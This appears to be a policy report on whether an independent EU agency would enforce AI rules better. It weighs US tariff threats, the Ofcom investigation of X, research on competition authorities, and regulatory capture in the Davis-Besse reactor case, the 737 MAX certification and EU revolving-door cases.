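Without threats, the EU is always 10 better off if it enforces its rules, and the US is always 5 better off without tariffs. The EU therefore enforces its rules, and the US accepts this without imposing tariffs.

Now suppose the US commits to imposing tariffs whenever the EU enforces. The EU gets −5 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing. The US gets 0 instead of −6 and never has to impose the tariffs.

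An independent agency would remove the bottom row of the table, because the Commission could no longer call off enforcement. The US would then get −11 with tariffs and −6 without them. Mariniello expects the US to keep making threats but to find retaliation too costly to sustain, which would bring back the first outcome.

That depends on the US being able to back down. If the US has bound itself to retaliate and the EU has bound itself to enforce, their payoffs are −5 and −11, which is worse for both than if the Commission had given in. With these numbers, enforcement is worthwhile for the EU only if the chance of retaliation is below two-thirds. An agency would help if it brought the chance below that level; otherwise, the EU would do better with an enforcer that could back down.

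Mariniello himself gives an example of the US accepting such losses. In early 2025 it put a 25% tariff on the foreign content of vehicles from Canada and Mexico, which hurt American manufacturers and raised car prices. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President needed Congress's approval for such tariffs, but he can still retaliate against foreign measures that the US considers discriminatory.

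The game also has only one round and one opponent. In reality, the US might accept a loss in a dispute with the EU to discourage Britain or Canada from enforcing similar rules. Retaliation that looks irrational in the table could then make sense.

### Other targets for a threat

An agency would take away the Commission's power to drop a case, but the US could still press the Commission to propose a weaker law, or press national governments to cut the agency's budget. Bruegel reports that in 2021 the Commission suspended work on an EU digital levy under American pressure. In 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services, after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts. Both episodes involved rules the EU had not yet adopted, so an independent enforcement agency would not have prevented either.

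The US can also pressure individuals. In December 2025 it imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, citing concerns about free speech and the treatment of American platforms. Protection from dismissal would not shield an agency's chair from such restrictions.

Most of these other routes, such as changing an agency's founding law, are slower and more public than a call to the commissioner in charge of a case. An agency would therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for the EU to give in.

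### What happened to Ofcom and X

Mariniello's real-world example is Ofcom, the British regulator for telecoms, broadcasting and online safety. On 12 January 2026 it began investigating X over reports that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The US State Department threatened the United Kingdom with retaliation. Mariniello considers the threats "empty" because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines.

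Ofcom has continued the investigation. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, states that some pornography on X had remained accessible to account holders who had not proved they were adults. X changed its systems, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. X had also promised in May to review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average (News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026)). X met its agreed targets for faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how it handled such content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

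The High Court also supported Ofcom on 30 October, when it dismissed a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to the regulator's demands for data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). In February, Ofcom had demanded detailed data on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies called the demands disproportionate, and X said that complying would cost it millions of pounds. Another case, on how Ofcom calculates its fees and maximum fines, was still undecided.

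Ofcom has not yet faced the hardest test, which is how the US would respond to a large fine against X. By mid-October it had not issued even a provisional finding against the company. The Commission, supposedly the weaker enforcer, had already ruled against X under the DSA in December 2025, although it had started that case two years earlier.

The US has also put pressure on the British government over matters that ministers do control. In August the government signalled that it might reconsider its Digital Services Tax after President Trump threatened 100% tariffs (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The tax takes 2% of the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Politics Home's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026) reported that in September American diplomats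 summoned British officials to the embassy and criticised the Online Safety Act, the law that Ofcom is enforcing against X. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the tax and the online safety rules have both held up a technology agreement between the two countries.

The American threats are less empty than Mariniello suggests. Ministers could ask Parliament to weaken the Act, and they can direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice for exceptional reasons, including relations with a foreign government. But the threats do not prove that Ofcom's independence diverted the pressure elsewhere, because the US first threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020.

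Independence also does not help a regulator collect its fines. According to *Tariffs and conditions apply*, a newsletter from the Labour-aligned group ThinkLabour (Jitendra, 2026), companies had paid two of Ofcom's 11 online safety fines. Ofcom fined the online forum 4chan a total of £520,000, and 4chan replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. Large AI developers with offices and customers in Europe could not ignore a fine so easily.

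### The study of competition authorities

Gilardi found that governments delegated to regulators in order to make their own policies more credible. Governments also copied one another. Neither reason for delegating shows that it worked. Of the studies in this report, Koop and Hanretty's is the most detailed attempt to measure the results.

One study examined independent competition authorities in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014. When a country reformed its authority, the study counted the old and new versions as separate bodies, for a total of 46. It scored each authority's formal independence on 18 features of the law, such as the length of its leaders' terms, the grounds for dismissing them and who controlled the budget.

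The study measured quality using the one-to-five star ratings that Global Competition Review, a trade publication, gives to competition authorities each year. Its editors combine a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, with interviews and data on budgets, staff and cases. The ratings mainly reflect how well an authority works, for example whether it chooses good cases and analyses them properly. They do not measure whether prices fall or markets become more competitive.

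Authorities with more independence got better ratings, even after Koop and Hanretty allowed for staff numbers, legal powers and the general quality of government. An average authority had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars. If its independence rose to the top fifth and nothing else changed, the chance increased to just over 40%. Stronger legal powers had a similar effect.

Staff numbers also mattered. Koop and Hanretty estimated that adding 100 people to an average authority would help less than greater independence would, but their model implies larger gains for small bodies. In their model, doubling an authority's staff would improve its rating about as much as that increase in independence. If this applied to AI, hiring another 36 people for the AI Office's evaluation unit might help as much as making it independent, and could happen much sooner.

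Koop and Hanretty had also expected authorities that had to report more to politicians to do better work. If anything, those authorities did worse, though the result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Most of the reporting duties were routine, such as sending annual plans and budgets to the government. Koop and Hanretty suggest that this paperwork may waste time or let politicians regain influence, but they do not conclude that regulators should be unaccountable. An AI agency might do better with more specific duties, such as publishing its reasons for closing a case.

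### Independence in law and in practice

Other research suggests that legal independence alone may achieve little. Bruegel cites a 2010 study by Ma, who found that competition authorities enforced antitrust and merger law better when they were independent in practice. The effect disappeared when governments granted independence on paper but kept some political control. Guidi confirmed this in a 2015 article on competition policy in the EU.

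This looks inconsistent with Koop and Hanretty, who measured legal independence and still found an effect. They point out that in established democracies, regulators with more legal independence also tend to be more independent in practice. Their earlier paper, *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2012), describes the assumption behind delegation as a long causal chain that can fail at any step. The law has to make the agency independent in practice, that independence has to change its decisions, and the decisions have to produce better outcomes.

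A regulator can lose its independence suddenly. The US Federal Trade Commission had one of the higher independence scores in Koop and Hanretty's data, and its rating rose to five stars. Its statute still contains the words protecting commissioners from removal, so a researcher using the same method today would probably give it much the same score, even though the President can now dismiss them at will. In the United Kingdom, ministers pushed out the chair of the competition authority in January 2025 because they wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

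Research on other sectors is less consistent. According to Bruegel, a 2022 review by Koop and Jordana found that studies of utilities and financial services tended to show either a positive effect or no significant effect. Jordana and Rosas studied banking regulators in 81 countries and concluded that the benefits of independence depended largely on each country's political context. Banking supervision is closer to AI safety than competition policy is, because much of the work in both is preventing rare but severe failures.

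### What the studies cannot show

The biggest problem with applying Koop and Hanretty's results to the European debate is that they compared more and less independent agencies, leaving out authorities that were part of a ministry, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice. The EU has to choose between an agency and a department of the Commission. Global Competition Review has given top ratings in several years to both the Antitrust Division and the Commission's competition department, so an enforcer can evidently do excellent work without being a separate agency.

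The sample also included large exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office improved from four stars to five despite a low independence score. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score after a reform in 2013 but only three stars.

Cause and effect are hard to separate. Well-run countries may be more likely both to make their regulators independent and to staff them with capable people. Koop and Hanretty used a World Bank measure of government effectiveness to control for this, but a single measure probably cannot capture everything that makes a government competent. A government might also give more freedom to a regulator that has already proved itself. Koop and Hanretty tested whether good ratings influenced accountability and found no sign of it, but they do not report the same test for independence.

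Comparing an authority before and after a reform would be more convincing, but their data include only a few useful cases. The Greek and Mexican authorities each gained half a star after reforms that made them more independent. The Spanish and Portuguese authorities also became more independent, but their ratings did not change, while the Dutch one lost half a star. Spain and the Netherlands merged several regulators at the same time, so even these comparisons are unclear.

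The ratings have weaknesses as well. In one early survey, only about one in seven invited experts took part. Many of the lawyers and economists surveyed make their living from competition cases, and may favour authorities that work the way they do. Global Competition Review also gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, such as those against former state-owned companies. An independent authority will find this easier, so the ratings partly measure independence. Koop and Hanretty found only a moderate correlation (0.38) between the ratings and business executives' views of how effective anti-monopoly policy was.

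Quality is even harder to measure in safety regulation, because serious accidents are rare and an aviation regulator's record depends heavily on the manufacturers and airlines it oversees. Regulators have hardly any record of enforcement in frontier AI yet.

The evidence makes it reasonable to expect some benefit from an independent AI agency if politicians respect its independence, but it does not support Mariniello's prediction of a great improvement. Koop and Hanretty think their findings should apply to other kinds of regulator, but they caution that competition authorities deal with companies from across the economy, while most regulators deal with a single industry, which has more opportunity to influence them. Their study measured only independence from politicians. Carrigan and Poole (2015) credit that independence with more durable policies and deeper expertise, but warn that it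 can increase the risk of capture by the industry.

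## Capture in nuclear and aviation regulation

An agency that politicians cannot control may still serve the companies it deals with every day. Critics have accused the NRC of this since workers found a hole in an Ohio reactor in 2002, and the FAA since two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. But regulators also fail because they lack staff or information, and that problem needs a different remedy.

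### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because nobody else cares about it as much. If a safety rule cost an aircraft manufacturer $100 million and was worth $2 to each of 100 million passengers, passengers together would gain twice what the manufacturer lost. But hardly any passenger would write to the regulator over $2, while the manufacturer could justify spending millions on lawyers and lobbyists.

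Stigler's argument does not explain why elected politicians do not notice and stop what the regulator is doing. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole offered an answer in 1991, with a model of Congress, an agency and a company. At first, only the company knows its true costs. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of them, which it can report to Congress or hide, but cannot forge.

Suppose the company can do a job for $80 million, and Congress will pay $100 million unless someone proves that the job costs less. If the agency reports its proof, the company loses $20 million in profit. The company will therefore offer officials anything up to that amount to keep quiet, perhaps as well-paid jobs later. If Congress could check the costs itself, the company would gain nothing from the officials' silence. In this model, the company's private information makes capture possible. In safety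 regulation, the hidden fact might be a design flaw, which the company would avoid having to fix if officials kept quiet.

Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting what it finds, or by reducing what the company gains from secrecy, for example by paying only the costs that auditors have confirmed. But the company then has less reason to cut its costs, because it cannot keep the savings.

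Officials may also favour an industry without expecting anything in return. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that officials are more easily persuaded by people who share their background, have higher status or belong to the same social circles. An FAA engineer who studied with Boeing's engineers and admires their work might accept an argument from them that would seem weak coming from a passengers' group. Cultural capture is hard to detect because the officials believe they are serving the public.

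Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that people use the word "capture" too freely. They say anyone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest called for and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. By this test, an agency that agrees with a company because the company is right is not captured. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does some good, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation.

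### Bank lobbying and enforcement

Some of the best statistical evidence comes from American banks. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied than against similar banks that did not. For example, if 10% of banks that did not lobby faced enforcement action, about 5.5% of similar banks that lobbied would.

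Better behaviour by lobbying banks is unlikely to explain Lambert's result. These banks were riskier and performed worse than the others, and the result held when Lambert used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of lobbying from differences in how well banks were run and how often they broke rules.

Lobbyists might still give regulators useful information. If a bank convinces its supervisor that a problem is under control, the supervisor can sensibly send investigators elsewhere. A Cato Institute brief based on the study concludes that the results fit capture better, but that the information explanation is hard to rule out. Bruegel cites similar evidence on mergers from a 2018 study by Fidrmuc and colleagues, which found that American authorities were less likely to challenge a merger if the buyer had lobbied before announcing it.

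### Fees, inspectors and careers at the NRC

Nuclear companies pay for most of the NRC's work through fees. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the NRC then sets its fees to recover most of that amount. In a September 2026 letter to the NRC, the Democratic legislators Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray distinguish service fees, which the NRC charges for particular reviews and inspections, from annual fees, which it charges licence holders in general. The law excludes some costs from both. Operators as a group save money if the NRC is small, and they can lobby Congress to keep it small, although a reactor operator cannot switch to a more lenient regulator in the way that banks could switch to a more lenient credit rating agency.

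The NRC also keeps inspectors stationed at each nuclear plant, usually at least two. They see equipment and attend meetings that a visiting inspector would miss. They may become friends with the people they inspect, so the NRC moves them to another site after seven years at most. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn how a complicated plant works.

Inspectors on site can learn things the company has not reported. In February 2007 the NRC heard from its inspectors at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant, that the operator had commissioned a study for an insurance dispute. The study concluded that the hole in the reactor could have formed in a few weeks, much faster than the operator had told the NRC. But inspectors can also miss the importance of what they see. In 2000, two years before the hole was discovered, an inspector there was shown a photograph of rust and boric acid on top of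 the reactor, which GAO (2004), the US Congress's audit office, later published.

Many people move between these regulators and the industries they oversee. Jeffrey Merrifield, an NRC commissioner from 1998 to 2007, then took a senior post at the Shaw Group, a company that built nuclear plants. At the FAA, Ali Bahrami ran the office that certified large aircraft, left in 2013 for the aerospace industry's trade association, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Neither career is evidence of wrongdoing. An official who hopes for an industry job may go easy on companies, or may try to impress them with expertise and toughness. Banning such moves would make it harder to recruit people who understand reactors and aircraft.

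### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse is a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the head, about 15 centimetres thick. Control rods pass through the head in metal tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside. In early 2001, operators of similar reactors found cracks running around some nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could force the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose cooling water.

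In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles for cracks by 31 December or justify waiting longer. The inspections required a shutdown. By mid-November, the operators of all but one of the 12 reactors in the two highest-risk groups had agreed to acceptable dates. The exception was Davis-Besse, whose operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned refuelling on 30 March 2002. Operators of all six other reactors of the same make had already found cracks.

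According to the NRC inspector general's report, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft shutdown order for the plant on 16 November. He wrote that it would be "unacceptable" for a reactor to run past December without the inspection. The NRC's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

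About a week later, on the director's instructions, a senior manager told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. The same afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take extra precautions in case of an accident.

NRC staff discussed the offer on 28 November and voted twice. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. The second question favored the company because the draft order rested on its failure to show that the reactor was safe, whereas staff were now judging only whether an accident was likely. The NRC accepted the offer the next day and took a year to document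 its reasons.

The inspections in February found cracks in five of the 69 nozzles. During repairs, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel beside one nozzle, leaving a hole about 13 centimetres long and almost as wide. Only the stainless steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held back the cooling water.

### Whether FirstEnergy had captured the NRC

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had delayed the shutdown "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. He also found that NRC staff had come to expect absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law requires only a lack of "reasonable assurance" that it is safe. The director said he had lacked a regulatory basis for the order, but nobody else the inspector general interviewed shared that concern. FirstEnergy's president said the company would have shut down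 voluntarily if the NRC had telephoned and insisted.

Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* and called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the NRC had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the cracks were within the range its staff had predicted. The staff did not know about the corrosion, so he thought it unfair to judge their decision by it. He accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offer.

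Meserve is right about hindsight. The corrosion came from an older mistake shared by the NRC and the industry. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993 that operators would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage, and the NRC agreed. The mistake could be cultural capture or an ordinary engineering error. FirstEnergy employees also misled the NRC in 2001 to avoid the early shutdown, as the company accepted in a 2006 agreement with prosecutors.

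The delay comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard. The NRC's draft order set out what safety required, FirstEnergy lobbied against it, and the NRC settled on a date roughly halfway between its deadline and the company's. This looks like weak capture at most, because the NRC still made FirstEnergy shut down six weeks earlier than the company wanted. The NRC also had an official goal of reducing unnecessary costs for operators, so its staff were following policy when they considered the company's finances. GAO found that problems in the NRC's programmes, which both agencies had identified earlier, contributed to the incident, and that these problems persisted.

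### How the FAA delegates certification

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA has to find that the design meets its safety rules. A modern airliner requires thousands of separate findings, far more than the FAA's engineers could make alone. Congress therefore lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to make many of them, an arrangement called delegated certification. It works roughly as follows:

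1. The manufacturer lists the rules that apply to the design and proposes how it will show that each part complies.
2. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and calculations.
4. For delegated items, other employees of the manufacturer, known as authorised representatives, check the results and find on the FAA's behalf that the design complies.
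5. The FAA supervises this work and issues the certificate.

The representatives know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. But Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions, so a finding that delays an aircraft may damage their careers. Boeing had about 1,500 of them while developing the 737 MAX. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX, including the one for the software involved in the crashes.

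### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of an aircraft that entered service in the 1960s. Boeing gave it larger engines to compete with a new Airbus, and had to mount them further forward. In some manoeuvres the new engines made the nose tend to rise too far, which can cause a wing to lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS took the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air from a single sensor, although the MAX carried two. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

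*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how the software got through certification. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present the MAX as nearly identical to the older model.

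In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to report it.

In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

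The most important change came in March 2016, after test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed. Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that worked at low speeds too and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees before. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Because the manual left MCAS out, most pilots did not know it existed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request to the FAA.

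Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the redesigned system failed. In June 2016 an authorised representative raised the danger of a faulty sensor and of MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the concern, and the representative did not take it to the FAA, which certified the MAX in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

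### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

In November 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. People who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to respond, but some may have played it down because their employer ran the survey.

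The FAA also learned of the problem and took formal action against Boeing over undue pressure in November 2018, a month after the first 737 MAX crash (FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* quotes the official account). In draft results from the FAA's 2020 survey of its safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report safety problems. Many thought senior managers cared too much about companies' business goals.

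### What the investigators concluded

The House committee's Democratic majority staff called the failure of oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". They based this partly on cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. One case concerned lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general used more cautious language in February 2021. He found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that it was inadequate. The FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an old design, and its engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. He also found that the delegation structure gave Boeing's representatives too little independence. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations. Two remain open,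 including one to update the rule for certifying changed versions of existing aircraft.

The Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee led another investigation, which ended in December 2020. His staff found that while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots would react if MCAS failed. The staff also thought FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

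### The 2020 reforms and the door-plug failure

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates any findings on a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react to that feature. The FAA must also approve new authorised representatives at large manufacturers and assign each one an FAA contact. Managers who interfere with the representatives' work can be fined.

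The 2020 law kept delegation, and Boeing soon won relief from one of the law's other requirements. Most modern airliners have a central system that shows pilots which fault to deal with first. The FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the MAX, partly because of the cost. The law required this system on any aircraft certified after December 2022, which would have covered two unfinished versions of the MAX. Boeing lobbied for an exemption, and Congress granted it that month in return for other safety improvements. Legislators can therefore give a company what it wants even when the regulator has no say.

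On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a new MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The accident, which was unrelated to MCAS or the approval of the design, showed that the FAA had also supervised Boeing's factories poorly. The agency's head admitted that it had relied too much on checking paperwork. He capped production of the MAX and sent more inspectors to the factories.

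An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported a month later that Boeing's representatives still had reason to fear retaliation, because managers could influence their pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

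That same month, the FAA let Boeing's representatives resume issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, but only in alternate weeks. Every finished aircraft needs this certificate, which confirms that it is safe to fly, and the FAA had issued them itself for the MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June 2025, so delegation continued into 2026 with closer supervision.

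### Lack of expertise or capture

If the FAA mainly lacked staff and knowledge, it should have made its worst mistakes where it did not understand the aircraft, and its managers should have followed their own experts when those experts understood a problem. If Boeing had captured the FAA, managers would have sided with the company even when their staff knew better, and kept doing so after the FAA had more money and information.

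The certification of MCAS fits the first explanation better. The FAA did not know about the 2016 redesign or the simulator test, and its office overseeing Boeing was small. European and Canadian regulators also accepted the MAX without discovering the flaw, although they relied heavily on the FAA's work. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one tried. A deceived agency is not captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since it may have wanted to do the right thing.

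The overruled experts, the influence on the simulator tests and the FAA's reaction to the first crash are harder to explain by a lack of knowledge. In December 2018 the FAA's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, because it thought a warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable until then. That could have been an honest misjudgement, but the FAA knew by then what MCAS could do and still gave Boeing the benefit of the doubt.

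Comparing how FAA managers treated Boeing and Airbus would help separate the two explanations. If they overruled their experts equally often for both companies, they may simply have been less cautious than their engineers. If they did it mostly for Boeing, capture would be more likely. It would also help to know how often managers demanded more from a company than their engineers thought necessary. The House committee's examples cannot show this because its investigators were looking for cases that favoured Boeing.

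The two explanations can both be true. Manufacturers had lobbied for years for more delegation, and a law that President Trump signed three weeks before the Lion Air crash pushed the FAA to delegate more. The less work the FAA's engineers do themselves, the less they know about new designs, and the more they have to trust the manufacturer. More money would help only if the FAA used it to do more of the technical work itself and managers took the results seriously.

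### Why removal protection would not have helped

The FAA's head can be dismissed at will, but there is no sign that this influenced the certification of the MAX. Michael Huerta served a full five-year term under two presidents, from January 2013 to January 2018, and both the redesign of MCAS and the certification of the MAX happened in that time. No president or cabinet member is known to have told him to approve the aircraft. The people who needed protection were the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and they needed it from Boeing.

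Removal protection might have mattered more after the second crash. Boeing's chief executive reportedly called President Trump on 12 March 2019 to argue that the MAX was safe. Regulators in China and Europe had already grounded the plane, but the FAA said that evening that it saw no basis to ground it. The next day, Trump himself announced that the MAX would stop flying. It is not clear that a better-protected administrator would have acted sooner.

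The NRC's commissioners had removal protection in 2001, but the NRC still let Davis-Besse keep running. FirstEnergy did not need a politician's help because it could negotiate directly with the staff. Letting any of the three people who voted for the shutdown order take their objections to the commissioners might have been more useful than removal protection. However, the NRC had a formal procedure for dissent, and all three told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to use it.

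## Capture in EU agencies and in the oversight of AI

The European evidence mostly concerns conditions that make capture more likely, such as officials leaving for the industry they regulated and agencies depending on that industry's fees. No inquiry into an EU agency has traced a company's influence to a specific decision the way investigators did for Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX.

### The banking regulator who joined a bank lobby

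The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts detailed banking rules and tests whether banks could survive a crisis. On 18 April 2019 a recruitment firm contacted its executive director, Adam Farkas, about running the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and lobbies the EBA. He had interviews from May to July, received an offer on 29 July and told the EBA's chair about it on 1 August. In the meantime he kept working on matters that affected AFME's members, including how the EU should apply new international capital rules. The EBA cut off his access to confidential information on 23 September, more than seven weeks after he told the chair.

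The EBA considered forbidding the move but decided that conditions would be enough. It barred Farkas from lobbying EBA staff or contacting them professionally for two years, and from helping AFME for 18 months on subjects he had handled in his last three years at the agency.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, ruled in May 2020 that the EBA should have forbidden the job, and that if this case did not justify a ban, no case would. Farkas could not forget what he knew, and nobody could check whether he was coaching AFME's lobbyists in private. According to the Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*, the EBA accepted the criticism and later barred him from the board of a second financial lobby group. It now normally suspends a person's access to confidential information as soon as it learns that they plan to join the industry.

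Nobody showed that Farkas had favoured the banks, but for three and a half months he had a reason to please them that his employer did not know about. There is some evidence that such incentives affect decisions. In 2018, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality.

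### Cooling-off periods and declarations of interest

EU staff must tell their agency about any job they plan to start within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with the agency's interests, the agency can forbid it or set conditions. For the first year after leaving, former senior staff normally may not lobby their old colleagues on matters they handled. During a cooling-off period, inside information goes out of date and personal contacts weaken. A company also gains less by offering a job to an official who cannot start it for two years.

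EU agencies seldom forbid former staff from taking a new job. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026) reviewed the rules of 15 agencies and 54 files from nine of them. The files included 34 notifications from former staff, about half of them for private-sector jobs, and the agencies rejected one of the 34. In another case, an agency made someone wait until ten months after they last saw sensitive information before starting a new job. The low refusal rate does not prove that agencies are lax, because many of the jobs may have been harmless and some people may not ask if they expect a refusal.

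The lack of monitoring is more worrying, because only four of the 15 agencies had rules for checking whether former staff kept to their conditions. The food safety authority, one of the more active agencies, searches the internet for the names of former senior staff and sends them a reminder every six months.

The EU staff rules leave a bigger gap for board members, because they do not cover the many who are national officials and sit on the board part-time. The European Court of Auditors' *‘Revolving doors’* called this a legal vacuum in 2022, and by 2026 only seven of the 15 agencies had adopted rules of their own. ESMA can only recommend a restriction to the national authority that employs the board member. An AI agency could avoid this problem if it were run by full-time members, as AMLA is, and its founding law applied the staff rules to them.

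In declarations of interest, officials and outside experts list their shares, former employers and paid work, and the agency keeps them away from cases that involve those companies. In 2012 the Court of Auditors examined four agencies and found that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. Corporations and Health Watch's *European Court Criticizes EU regulatory agencies on oversight of conflicts of interest* (2012) reported that the aviation agency, EASA, performed worst. Agencies have tightened their rules since, but ten years later the auditors found that most still relied almost entirely on what people chose to report.

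Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire if the agency does not act on it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins, and earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not have to, and the people they advised failed to correct for it. A declaration is therefore useful mainly when the agency excludes the person who made it from the decision.

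Companies have a strong incentive to look for conflicts of interest among a regulator's experts when a decision goes against them. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert consulted by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was working on a rival product. An AI developer could challenge a fine on the same ground if one of the regulator's evaluators had consulted for a competitor.

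### The medicines agency's fees and experts

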